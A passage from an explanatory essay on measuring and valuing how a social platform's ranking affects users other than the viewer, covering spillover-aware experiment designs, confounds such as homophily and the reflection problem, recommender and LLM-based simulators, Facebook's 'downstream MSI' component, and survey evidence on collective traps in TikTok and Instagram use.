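where a smaller *α* means a heavier tail. The size of the platform does not appear in the formula. For viewing time, Snap's data give an *α* of 14.9. To keep the loss below 5%, each group would then need 47% of all viewers and creators, so the platform could run only one such test at a time. For posts watched to the end, each group would need more than half, which is impossible. The data can't establish that the tail is heavy, and with a lighter one the loss would shrink as the platform grew. Shen and colleagues calculate that it might do so very slowly, with a hundredfold increase in posts reducing a 19% loss only to 17%.

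A less drastic design keeps every creator visible to every viewer. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ba, 2023) describes a method that ranks all posts twice for each viewer, once with the old model and once with the new. Each post then takes its position from the ranking by the model assigned to its creator's group, which is where it would appear if that model were fully launched. Sometimes two posts end up with the same position. Such ties are rare if each group contains only about 1% of creators, as in a version from Facebook's marketplace, but most platforms are too small to detect effects on so few creators. Larger groups cause more ties, and breaking them by coin toss can bias the comparison against the smaller group.

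### Switching everyone back and forth

A switchback test alternates all users between the new ranking and the old one in successive periods. Everyone has the same ranking at any given time, so there are no spillovers between groups, but the effects of one period spill over into the next.

The linear model shows roughly how serious these problems are. Suppose one round of influence takes a day, the platform switches every week, and analysts compare the average treated week with the average untreated week. When *νρ* is 0.5, the estimated launch effect is 0.072, while the true effect is 0.10. When *νρ* is 0.9, the estimate is 0.046, slightly lower than a standard A/B test would give, while the true effect is 0.50. The extra posting is still building up when each treated week ends, and much of it continues into the following week. Four-week periods would raise this second estimate to 0.21, but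 with so few switches a holiday or an election could easily distort the result.

Su and Yan reject switchbacks for measuring creators because creators' habits carry over from one period to the next and their responses take days to appear. According to Brennan and colleagues, switchbacks also require a large part of the platform's traffic for short periods, which is hard to accept on a large production system.

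Platforms can use the same idea without treating everyone. In the linear model, average posting across both groups rises in proportion to the increase in the share treated. Platforms can therefore estimate the launch effect by comparing two periods with different shares, without knowing who is friends with whom. But in Trencséni's example, going from 10% to 20% treated raises average posting by only 0.5%. If people post 1% less in the second period because of the summer holidays, the estimate will have the wrong sign.

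### Tracing shares in the logs

Some platforms keep the standard assignment of users and change the calculation instead. Tencent, which owns Weixin, uses an estimator of this kind for sharing features. Cheng and colleagues take three numbers for each user from the logs: views by others that came from posts the user discovered and shared, views by others that came from posts the user had received and passed on, and views the user made through other people's shares. Dividing the second number by the third for a whole group gives *q*, the further views that each view through a share leads to. The estimated total after a launch is

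views from discoverers' shares / (1 − *q*)

per user, and the launch effect is the difference between the treated and control groups' totals.

For example, suppose discoverers' shares lead to 1.00 view per user in the control group and *q* is 0.20, for a total of 1.25. In the treated group, the values are 1.02 and 0.21, for a total of 1.29, which is 3.3% higher. With equal groups, a simple comparison of the views that each group's shares produced would show an increase of only 2.6%, because treated users pass on more of what they receive but receive no more than control users do during the test.

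This estimator gave a 0.55% increase for the redesigned sharing interface, while the ordinary comparison gave 0.29%. A version that counted only one further round of sharing gave 0.27%, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.160). Tencent launched the feature to everyone because of the 0.55% estimate. Cheng and colleagues state that a comparison of the periods before and after the launch confirmed the benefit, but they give no figures.

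The method needs complete records of who shared each post with whom. Its proof also assumes that every view through a share leads to the same average number of further views, regardless of the user or the post. In simulations that broke this assumption, the estimates remained nearly unbiased. When Cheng and colleagues compared 200 pairs of groups with identical interfaces, the method produced about as many false positives as expected by chance. But it can't count influence that leaves no record, such as when Ben starts telling jokes of his own because Ana shared more funny videos.

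Zhan and colleagues designed another estimator, which accounts for competition between creators. It uses a neural network to predict which of the top 15 promoted videos the platform would show each viewer if all creators were treated, and if none were. On Weixin, its estimates were close to the benchmark for all three outcomes, including the one where the ordinary test's estimate had the wrong sign. It works best when the platform chooses from a short list, and it assumes that the supply of videos doesn't change.

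### Effects that cross every boundary

Each of these designs depends on the effects staying within a cluster, an audience, a period or a chain of recorded shares. But changes in the shared discussion reach people on both sides of any such boundary. Kuaishou's clusters have about 5,000 members each, and people in neighbouring clusters hear the same politicians and watch the same news. Two-sided separation can keep a post out of half the feeds, but a journalist who reads it can repeat its claim on television to people in both halves.

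Assigning whole countries, as in the test that Brennan and colleagues analysed, would come closer, since each country's political debate is partly its own. But there are few countries to compare, and a scandal or an election in one of them could hide a modest effect. A switchback test changes the discussion for everybody, but hostility that has built up over months will not disappear when the old ranking returns for a week.

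A/B tests can also miss creators' slower responses. A political party is unlikely to rewrite its campaign because 2% of its readers have a new ranking. An ego cluster can give one creator a mostly treated audience, but that creator's competitors are divided between the groups, so the test can't show what happens once they have all adapted to one another. The test would also have to last long enough for creators to adapt. The Weixin test took eight days, LinkedIn's 14 and Kuaishou's 45, whereas Facebook's researchers were still hearing about changes in parties' posts more than a year after its 2018 reform. A separated platform that ran for a year could in theory capture such changes, but its users would have fewer posts to choose from throughout.

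People who don't use the platform belong to neither group in an A/B test, and the platform has no record of their outcomes. Researchers could assign whole towns to different rankings and compare vaccination rates among all residents, including those who never open the app. This would detect the effects of claims that pass between neighbours, but not of claims that reach both sets of towns through national television.

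## What a model of effects between users must contain

An experiment estimates the average effect of one change to a ranking. To account for effects on other users each time it fills a feed, a platform would also need a model that predicts those effects for particular users and posts.

### The quantity to estimate

Suppose a platform can show user *i* either post *a* or post *b*. The difference this choice makes to everyone else is

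*C*ᵢ(*a*, *b*) = Σⱼ ( E[*U*ⱼ | *i* sees *a*] − E[*U*ⱼ | *i* sees *b*] )

where *j* runs over all users except *i*, *U*ⱼ is user *j*'s outcome over some chosen period, and E means the expected value. In the earlier example, where A forwarded post P but would not have forwarded Q, *C* for showing P instead of Q is −0.20, the combined loss to B and C.

Both expected values start from the same history and the same available posts. The ranking rule stays the same from then on, but the feeds it produces can change. If the model held Ben's later feeds fixed, it would miss the effects that reach him through creators and training data.

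Some behaviours, such as joining a group chat, spread only when several friends adopt them, so adding up the effects one user at a time does not always give the launch effect.

The effect of one showing is also far too small to measure by itself. Suppose that showing Ana one kind of post instead of another adds 0.1 minutes to the combined daily app time of her 150 friends. If each friend's time has a standard deviation of 30 minutes and varies independently, their combined time has a standard deviation of 367 minutes. An experiment would need about 210 million showings of each kind of post to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adjusting for earlier behaviour could reduce this to about 13 million if it removed 94% of the variance, as it did in Kuaishou's cluster test. A model therefore has to combine data from many users and posts and assume which of them are alike.

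### The parts of a model

**Exposure.** The model must predict who will see what Ana posts or shares. A list of her followers is not enough, because the ranker decides which of them see it. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 users under six ranking rules. When the ranker picked the most popular posts and comments across the platform, only 1.8% of all posts and comments ever appeared in a feed. When it reserved up to 60% of each feed for followed accounts and ranked both that portion and the rest by popularity, 74.3% appeared, but the best-connected creators gained the most visibility.

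The model also needs to predict what Ben does after seeing Ana's post and how the post affects him. The platform can record a reply but not whether Ben now understands a news story better. Boutilier and colleagues note that recommenders cannot observe some outcomes like this. They also note that the value of a series of items may differ from the sum of the items' separate values, for example when a user likes variety.

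Small errors in estimating users' responses can produce large errors in estimating the total effect. In the linear model of contagion, a platform that estimates the peer-effect product *νρ* at 0.90 when it is 0.95 will predict a social multiplier of 10 instead of 20.

A model of creators needs rules for how much they post, what they post about and when they leave. *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* (Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues, 2021) gives each simulated creator a level of satisfaction that depends on how often the platform recommends their work and how viewers react. Creators post more as satisfaction rises, shift towards topics that viewers responded well to, and leave if satisfaction falls too low. In one version, each extra recommendation adds less satisfaction than the last, so an extra recommendation raises satisfaction most for creators with small audiences.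 Boutilier and colleagues add that creators may want steady traffic or a varied audience, which a model based on total attention would leave out.

**The shared state.** For effects on public discussion, the model needs some measure *D*, such as the general hostility of debate, and a rule for how it changes. A simple rule is

*D* next week = *κ* × *D* this week + effect of this week's feeds + effect of outside events

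where *κ* is the share of hostility that persists from one week to the next. The last term matters because a war or a scandal can change the discussion without any change in ranking. Carvalho likewise includes an environment outside the recommender's reach among the minimum parts of such a model, because people act there on what they learned online.

The model must specify the **period** over which it measures effects. If *κ* is 0.95 and a new ranking adds one unit of hostility each week, *D* eventually rises by 20 units, but after eight weeks it has risen by only 6.7. Early effects can even have the opposite sign from later ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that people who give up smoking for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight, while the health benefits take much longer to appear. The model may also need several timescales, since a viewer can react within seconds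 while a creator may take months to change subject.

### Similar friends without any influence

Similar behaviour among friends is weak evidence of influence, even though platforms have vast records of it. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) ask why Ian might jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey might have inspired him, or they might both be on a bridge that is collapsing. They might also have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or because both like roller coasters and other thrills.

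Homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, can look like contagion. Suppose half of all users are hot-tempered and post something angry in 80% of weeks, while the other half are calm and do so in 20% of weeks. Nobody influences anybody, but 90% of friendships are between people of the same temperament. The table gives the chance that Ben posts something angry this week, depending on whether his friend Ana did last week.

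| What the analyst knows about Ben | Ana posted angrily | Ana did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 36% | 29 points |
| He posted angrily last week | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| He did not post angrily last week | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| He is hot-tempered | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| He is calm | 20% | 20% | 0 |

Ana's anger predicts Ben's because it is evidence of her temper, which is evidence of his. Controlling for Ben's earlier behaviour weakens this link but does not remove it, because one week's posts are an imperfect measure of his temper. The link disappears only when the analyst knows his temper.

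Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unobserved trait affects both who becomes friends and how they behave, observational data cannot identify influence without strong further assumptions. Even assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear is not enough. The analyst would have to observe either the traits that affect behaviour or those that affect friendship. They discuss a study by Aral and colleagues that compared users of a messaging service with others who matched them on 46 characteristics. This matching accounts for much of the similarity between friends, but a hidden trait could still explain part of the apparent influence.

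Friends also share surroundings. If a local factory closes, Ana and Ben may both post angrily about it without reading each other's posts. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats this as a separate source of error, so even complete data on users' personalities would not be enough to estimate how users affect each other.

An experiment can separate influence from similarity by randomly varying what Ana sees and observing Ben, as Facebook's voting experiments did. Suppose that hiding provocative posts from randomly chosen users makes them 10 percentage points less likely to post something angry. If seeing a friend's angry post makes people 20 points more likely to write one, the rate of angry posting among these users' friends will fall by 2 points. If there is no influence, it won't change. A model that treated the 29-point difference in the table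 as influence would predict a fall of 2.9 points even if the true effect were zero.

The platform could instead randomly withhold some of Ana's posts from Ben. This would isolate the effect of seeing those posts but miss anything she tells him in person. Varying what Ana sees measures the combined effect of her posts and what she tells him in person, but not how much each contributes.

### The reflection problem

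Comparing whole groups raises a different difficulty. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, distinguishes two ways a group might affect its members. A pupil might drop out of school because many classmates are dropping out, or because of the classmates' social background, regardless of what those classmates do. Keeping one pupil in school helps keep the others there only in the first case.

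For an online forum, the two effects can be written as

hostility = *β* × (forum's average hostility) + *γ* × (own temper) + *δ* × (forum's average temper)

where *β* is the effect of other members' behaviour and *δ* the effect of who they are. Averaging over the forum gives

average hostility = (*γ* + *δ*) × (average temper) / (1 − *β*)

Substituting this into the first equation leaves

hostility = *γ* × (own temper) + [(*βγ* + *δ*) / (1 − *β*)] × (average temper)

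We can estimate only the two coefficients in the last line from the data. Suppose both equal 1. Then *γ* is 1, but *β* could be 0.5 with *δ* at 0, or *β* could be 0 with *δ* at 1. Both pairs of values fit the data exactly. But if a new ranking directly lowers each member's hostility by one unit, each member's total fall is two units under the first pair and one unit under the second.

Manski calls this kind of difficulty the reflection problem, because the group's average reflects its members' behaviour. The problem can arise even without the *δ* term. If everyone in a forum has the same temper, or if all forums have the same average temper, an analyst still can't determine *β* from the data. An analyst who doesn't know which group people respond to can't infer it from their behaviour either.

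Platforms have more data on individual connections than Manski's model assumes. If Ana's friend Cara doesn't know Ben, and Cara's traits affect Ben only through Ana's behaviour, Cara's traits can help identify Ana's influence on him. Economists have used network data in this way, but the method fails if Cara and Ben are alike in some way the data doesn't record. A more reliable method is an experiment that changes the behaviour of randomly chosen members without changing who belongs to the forum.

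### A billion users

A platform with a billion users has about 10¹⁸ ordered pairs of users. Storing one four-byte number for each pair would take four million terabytes, and a single number could not show how Ana's effect on Ben depends on the post. Most pairs never interact, so the platform can start by keeping only those that do. If each user interacts with 150 friends, 150 billion pairs remain. Most of these pairs still have too little data to estimate separately, and users also affect strangers through creators and public discussion. The table compares four ways to simplify further.

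| Approach | Numbers to store | What it throws away |
|---|---|---|
| Five exposure totals per user | 5 billion | Which person caused each exposure |
| One average effect per post | One per post | Differences between viewers and between their friends |
| Low-rank structure with 50 factors | 100 billion | Relationships that fit no general pattern |
| Mean-field model | A few | The network |

An exposure total might be the number of hostile posts Ben received from friends today. The total counts all senders equally unless the platform weights them. In the 2010 voting experiment, only close friends had a detectable effect, so a simple count of friends who saw the banner would mostly consist of friends who seemed to make no difference.

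The model must estimate a post's effect on other users separately for each viewer, although an average effect per post would be the easiest to add to a ranking score. Suppose a rumour is worth 0.05 more to every viewer than the next-best post. Half of viewers would forward it, each doing 0.20 of harm, and the other half would keep it to themselves. The average harm is 0.10, so a ranker that subtracted the average would hide the rumour from everybody. The best choice would be to hide it only from those who would forward it.

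A low-rank model gives each user one list of numbers for how they affect others and another for how others affect them. It predicts Ana's effect on Ben by multiplying her first list by his second, much as X's retrieval stage matches users to posts. Such a model might learn that sports fans influence other sports fans, but not that Ben takes advice only from his sister. If it is trained on ordinary logs, its predictions could also reflect similarity between users rather than influence.

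In a mean-field model, each user responds to the average behaviour of the whole population. This suits the shared discussion, which reaches everyone, but it leaves out hubs. For Trencséni's network with hubs, the model would give a multiplier of about 1.4 instead of 2.4.

Showing one creator means not showing all the others, so in principle each recommendation affects every creator. The simulation by Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues simplifies this by assuming that a creator who isn't shown reacts in the same way whoever appears instead. The ranker then needs to estimate only the "uplift" of the creator it is considering, which is how much more that creator's future activity is worth if they are shown. Suppose creator 1's future activity is worth 10 if shown and 9 if not, and creator 2's is worth 4 if shown and 1 if not. Showing creator 1 gives a total of 10 + 1 = 11, and showing creator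 2 gives 9 + 4 = 13. The uplifts are 1 and 3, so they differ by 2, just as the totals do.

EcoAgent estimates uplift by predicting the creator's future twice, with and without the recommendation in the creator's history. This is close to the target quantity, but it measures the benefit to the creator. Measuring the effect on other users would require predicting what the creator will make and who will see it. The assumption also rules out rivalry, so it would fail if a creator changed subject because a particular competitor was doing well.

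### What simulators have shown

A simulator can include all of these parts and simulate years of use without risk to real users. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform for building such simulations. One example has 2,000 users and 80 creators who post more when they attract more engagement. Ranking by best match gave users an average total benefit of 130.77 over 300 periods. A ranking that moderately favoured creators with less engagement than average raised this to 161.34, a 23% increase. Favouring them more strongly reduced the benefit again, because users got posts far from their interests.

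This result shows that local ranking can be harmful if creators behave as the simulation assumes. Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues did not fit that behaviour to a real platform, and they state that their focus is on studying particular phenomena under controlled conditions. They did show that the software can recover a model's parameters from data, but the data came from a simulated model of the same kind, so the test checks the fitting method and not whether real users follow the model. EcoAgent was also tested in simulation, with 50 users and 10 creators at a time, partly because public datasets don't cover the creators' side.

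*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose opinions move towards those of their friends and of the creators they see, while creators move towards their audiences. When the recommender always favoured the creators closest to each user's opinion, users formed separate clusters around creators. When it instead aimed at the average opinion of everyone within three steps in the user's social network, clustering fell and satisfaction stayed high.

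They also ran the model on a Facebook network of 4,039 users. The friendships were real, but the researchers assigned the opinions, giving similar ones to people in the same community. The test shows that the model can run on a realistic network, but not that it predicts how opinions change. In the model, friends only pull each other's opinions closer together. If arguments with friends sometimes push people apart, recommending content closer to their friends' views might not have the same effect.

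Morini and colleagues fitted the hours when their simulated users are active to records from the social network Bluesky, and chose plausible values for the other settings. When the ranker picked the most popular posts on the platform, a post's popularity after two hours had a correlation of 0.98 with how often it appeared afterwards. Users reacted to posts at random, so the posts that succeeded were no better than the rest.

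The main differences between ranking rules varied in size but remained when the researchers changed the network, the length of the feed and other settings. On larger simulated platforms, for instance, ranking posts from followed accounts by popularity concentrated attention almost as much as ranking all the platform's posts by popularity. In the simulation, collaborative filtering showed nearly every post to someone, whereas studies using real records have found that it favours popular items. Morini and colleagues attribute this difference to their simplified setting, in which no post has lasting appeal. A model of exposure can therefore be wrong if it models users' responses too simply.

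### Simulated users who can write

Language models can simulate users who read posts and write replies, so researchers no longer have to specify every response by hand. But a reply can sound natural without being what a real user would write. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed such simulations in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that many relied only on people's judgement of whether the behaviour was believable. Even the most rigorous checks did not show that a model's output was accurate enough for its intended purpose, which is called operational validity.

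They also warn that a language model may repeat events from its training data. For example, a simulation of the 2020 US election might produce the right result because the training data covered the election, even if the simulation misrepresents how voters influence one another.

Seemingly trivial design choices can change a simulation's results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds of a game in which players either cooperate or cheat. Changing only the format of a strategic character's description, such as from a paragraph to a table, shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's by 1 point. In their simulation of a social network, measures of polarization also depended on how strongly similar users were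 connected and on who occupied the hubs. Polarization in real networks may well depend on these factors too, so a simulation needs evidence about the actual network. Newer language models may be less sensitive to wording, but models differ so much that each one needs testing.

Some researchers now compare simulated users with real ones. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model can predict how a particular person would respond to a given post. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) tested several ways of imitating X users in English and German. They argue that researchers should check a simulation's realism in the setting they fitted its parts to.

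Some purposes require simulated users to reply accurately, but accurate replies don't guarantee accurate totals, because small errors can grow as the users respond to one another. A simulation can also look like a real community but leave out a way that users affect one another. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated technology forum whose members do not try to get replies or visibility, so it can't show how creators adapt to a ranking that rewards attention.

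A more demanding check would be to predict the result of an experiment. A platform could fit a simulator to data from before a cluster test, predict the result for treated users and their friends, and compare the prediction with what happened. RecSim NG, EcoAgent and the two 2026 simulations of opinions and visibility were not checked this way. Passing such a check would support using the simulator for similar changes over a similar period, but predictions about public debate years later would still depend on assumptions that the check didn't cover.

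### Requirements for each channel

The four channels differ in what a platform can record and how long their effects take to appear. The time scales in the table are rough.

| Channel | Data needed | Time scale | Best available design | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion | Who saw, shared and answered what, and how recipients fared | Minutes to weeks | Cluster-randomised test, or random changes to what some friends see | Influence that leaves no record, such as conversation in person |
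| Creators | Each creator's audience and feedback, and the subject, tone and quality of their posts | Days to years | Ego clusters for early responses, two-sided separation for competition | How creators change what they make after a full launch |
| Shared discussion | Repeated surveys of users and non-users, including what they think others believe, and records of news coverage | Months to years | Random assignment of whole communities or regions | How much ranking changes the discussion, and what that does to each person |
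| Training data | Which reactions trained each version of the model, and the feeds it produced | Minutes to months | Retraining without one group's data, together with a data-diverted test | Reactions to posts that nobody saw |

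## How to value effects on other users

A platform with a model of effects between users could predict how showing Ana a post will affect Ben. Its staff would still have to decide whether that effect counts for or against the post, and how much. If the model predicts that Ben will write three long comments, they might be part of a conversation he enjoys or a quarrel that upsets him. Facebook's ranking made predictions about users other than the viewer, and it counted their engagement as a benefit in either case.

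### Downstream MSI

According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) score included a component that staff called "downstream MSI", which boosted posts likely to draw shares and comments further down a chain of reshares. A post's score for Ana could therefore depend on how Ben was likely to respond if she reshared it, and on how Ben's friends were likely to respond after him.

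These made-up predictions show how the component could change a feed. Suppose the ranker adds up expected points, with 1 point for a like and 30 for a significant comment. Ana will like a recipe with probability 0.30 and a rumour with probability 0.10. Further down the chain, the recipe will lead to 0.002 significant comments on average and the rumour to 0.02.

| Post | Points from Ana | Points from users further down | Total |
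|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Rumour | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The downstream points put the rumour first instead of the recipe. The rumour gets the same points whether the comments spread it or explain that it is false.

In internal memos that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Facebook's researchers wrote, "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares." In early tests, reducing the downstream component for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

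In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing this but said Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Any correction would therefore be judged by the same score that contained the suspected fault. If removing the downstream component worked by preventing arguments about false posts, the lost comments would lower MSI and count against the change.

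Accounts of the refusal differ. According to The Independent, Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, told the US Senate that Zuckerberg had declined to remove downstream MSI even in countries at risk of violence. Hagey and Horwitz write that Facebook was already making changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

An internal note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a plan to test removing the component for all posts in most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk, apart from the US. The existing change missed many civic posts there because the software for identifying them worked poorly. The test was to last a month, with 1% of users in each of three treatment groups and in the control group. The note refers to "proven effects on misinformation" from the earlier change. Like other small tests of changes whose effects spread between users,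 this one could understate the effect of a full launch.

The evidence comes from leaked documents and is incomplete. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, describes a collection of more than 1,300 documents, from which Gizmodo published redacted selections. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how much false content the 2020 change removed or how much it reduced engagement. Without both figures, we can't tell whether Zuckerberg turned down a large benefit to avoid a small loss or a small benefit to avoid a large loss. According to Harvard Magazine's *Facebook’s Failures* (2024), Horwitz later said that giving up 0.1% of daily usage for a 30% reduction in misinformation was "dead on arrival" at Facebook. He offered those numbers to illustrate the company's priorities, not as test results for downstream MSI.

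Facebook disputed the coverage in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), which accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of ascribing false motives to the company's leaders. A Journal reporter who had not worked on the series replied that the statement did not refute any specific fact, according to The Hill's *Facebook* (2021).

Facebook defended itself more fully in a staff memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. It said research had found that contact with friends and family was better for people's wellbeing, and that changes to one platform's ranking can't explain polarization across society. Both points may be right, but the memo doesn't address what the 2020 tests found about false content on Facebook.

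### The price of leaving alone and of leaving together

Economists often measure the value of a free service by asking people how much money they would accept to give it up. The question usually assumes that everyone else keeps using the service, so someone may ask for more partly because they fear being the only one left out. Economists then count this fear as a benefit of the service, although the fear exists only because other people use it.

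In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues separated the two by also asking American college students about a break that everyone would take together. They studied TikTok in July 2023 and Instagram in August and September. The final samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, and each question was about four weeks without the app.

Bursztyn and colleagues gave students a financial reason to answer honestly. For the first question, each student made a series of choices between keeping the account and deactivating it for a stated payment. These choices showed the student's price, the lowest payment they would accept. A computer would then draw an offer at random. A selected student whose price was below the offer would deactivate the account and receive the full offer. Naming a higher price could not increase the payment, and the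 student might miss an offer they would have liked.

Second, the researchers asked for the student's price if they had also asked all the other participants at the student's university to deactivate. Third, they asked the student to choose whether all participants, including the student, would deactivate together. The researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for their loss, so the student did not have to worry about making them worse off. The student could ask for money to accept this plan or offer to give up money to make it happen.

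| Average answer by users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

A draft from November 2023 gave slightly different figures, including $59 and $28 for the first and last TikTok answers.

Students would demand $55 to leave TikTok by themselves, but would pay $24 for nobody on campus to use it. These answers are consistent because they compare TikTok with different alternatives. If a campus where nobody uses TikTok is worth zero, using TikTok when everyone else does is worth −$24. Being the only one without it is worth $55 less than that, or −$79. If the second answer describes a campus where everyone else has left TikTok, being the only user is worth $39.

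| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| The student uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| The student doesn't | −$79 | $0 |

The average student is better off using TikTok by $55 if other students stay on it and by $39 if they leave. But the average student is $24 worse off when everyone on campus uses it than when no one does. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Adding up students' individual valuations would give a benefit of $55 per user instead of a loss of $24.

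Students without an account would also pay to have the others leave, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people. Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-User Externalities* that people who feel left out can join the app, whereas people who breathe dirty air can't escape it by polluting. Each person who joins increases the pressure on those still without an account.

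### How far to trust the prices

The collective break never took place because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up, and none reached that share. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked the Instagram participants how likely the break was to happen, the average answer was 45%. They acknowledge that the wording may have come close to deception. Someone who doubts that a choice will count may use it to make a gesture, such as offering money to abolish an app they complain about. However, students who thought the break more likely did not value it less.

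Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to the possibility of deactivating their accounts, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused would have preferred a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who took part. The averages therefore don't represent all students, let alone all users.

The way the questions were set up could have widened the gap between the two prices. Students could offer to pay up to about $200 for everyone to leave, but they could not offer to pay to leave alone, since anyone can close their own account for free. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this by assuming that everyone who would leave alone for nothing valued the app at −$210. The average price for leaving alone was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

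They also asked users of map apps the same questions, since maps presumably make few people feel left out. Students wanted to be paid for everyone to give up maps, so the method doesn't always produce a negative value. Still, the collective value of maps was lower than the individual one, perhaps because some people dislike technology companies or other people's use of phones. Part of the gap for social media may therefore have causes other than feeling left out, although the drop was significantly larger for Instagram than for maps.

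The result is weaker for Instagram than for TikTok. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay for everyone to leave, and the median user offered $10. Among Instagram users, 46% would pay, and the median user wanted $10 to accept everyone leaving. A separate question without money gave the opposite ranking, with 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferring a world without the app. The answers need not match, because the first question was about a month's break on campus and the second was about abolishing an app forever, but the reversal suggests that small changes in the question can greatly change the answers.

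Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take breaks from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They disclose founding the company in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). The data still give good reason to doubt that the usual price measures what TikTok is worth to these students, but less reason to trust the exact figure of −$24.

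The answer also depends on where people would go instead. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, found that other social apps gained more value when everyone lost TikTok than when one person gave it up. A student who offers to pay for a collective break may expect friends to gather on another app, and that app could have the same problem.

### From a platform to a ranking rule

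The experiments measure the value of a platform's existence, not of a way of ranking its posts, so the −$24 can't be divided among the posts a student sees in four weeks. Among users who wanted a world without the app they used, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed for fear of missing out. That fear might be just as strong with a chronological feed, as long as their friends still used the app. The policy brief suggests that algorithms and notifications may add to the fear by promoting posts people feel they have to know about, but the experiments did not vary what the apps showed.

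Researchers could ask the same pair of questions about a ranking rule. In the earlier example with a million users, each user gains 1 cent from seeing a sneering joke but loses 100 cents when everyone sees it. If the platform offered to remove the joke from Ana's feed alone, she would want about 1 cent in compensation. If it offered to remove the joke from every feed, she would pay up to 99 cents. If researchers asked only the first question, the joke would look worth showing.

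Ana could give the second answer only if she knew how the joke affected public discussion. People notice when they are left out of conversations on campus, but they can't easily tell that a stranger's feed led to the argument they had last night, so any price they put on removing that feed's effects would be a guess.

Valuing effects in money also gives more weight to people who have more of it. If Ben would pay $2 to avoid a month of insults and a richer user would pay $20 to keep the feed that provokes them, the total favours keeping the feed, though Ben may suffer more and have less to spend. Weighting users by what they could pay would be a judgement about fairness, which a platform can't settle by experiment.

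### Which outcomes count

The argument that began in Ana's feed kept Ben in the app for ten more minutes, which was a benefit as measured by engagement. If Ben says he would rather have avoided the argument, it was a harm by his stated preference. If it kept him awake, it also lowered his welfare. But he might have learned that he was wrong about the council's budget, which could make him a better-informed voter. Even a perfect prediction of Ben's behaviour wouldn't show which of these four measures to use.

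Two of these measures gave different results after Facebook's 2018 change. Hagey and Horwitz report that the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, but in surveys that summer, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen. Stated preferences are also an incomplete solution, because they concern only the person who answers. When Milli and colleagues ranked Twitter posts by readers' own ratings, the ranking did little to reduce attacks on the other side.

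A change to a recommender can improve one aspect of civic quality while worsening another. In the 2020 Facebook experiments, removing reshared posts left users knowing less about the news, but it also reduced what they saw from untrustworthy sources, as Fortune (2023) reports. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much misinformation one would tolerate for a given amount of knowledge.

A platform may face the same choice when it ranks whole subjects lower. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a drop in news visibility to later changes in Facebook's ranking. It cites research finding that people who see news tend to know more and have fewer misperceptions. A rule that spares users political quarrels could therefore also deprive them of information they need as voters.

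Counting other people's feelings can also give them a veto over what a user sees. Suppose Ana shares an accurate report of corruption in the party Ben supports, and reading it makes him miserable. If the ranker subtracts his misery from the report's score, enough sensitive supporters could keep criticism of their party out of other people's feeds. Many people would say that Ben's distress at true criticism should count for less than his distress at a threat, or for nothing. They may well be right, but someone would then have to decide which kinds of distress are legitimate.

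Even when everyone agrees on the measure, they may disagree about how much weight other users should have. Return to post P, which was worth 0.50 to user A and cost two friends 0.10 each, and post Q, which was worth 0.45 to A and affected nobody else. If the ranker multiplies effects on other users by *λ*, it prefers P when

0.50 − 0.20*λ* > 0.45

which means when *λ* is below 0.25. A platform that gives each friend as much weight as the viewer would show Q, and so would one that gives each friend a third as much. A platform that gives friends a tenth as much would show P. Local ranking sets *λ* to zero, which is one possible answer to the question of how much the friends matter.

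### Who sets the weights

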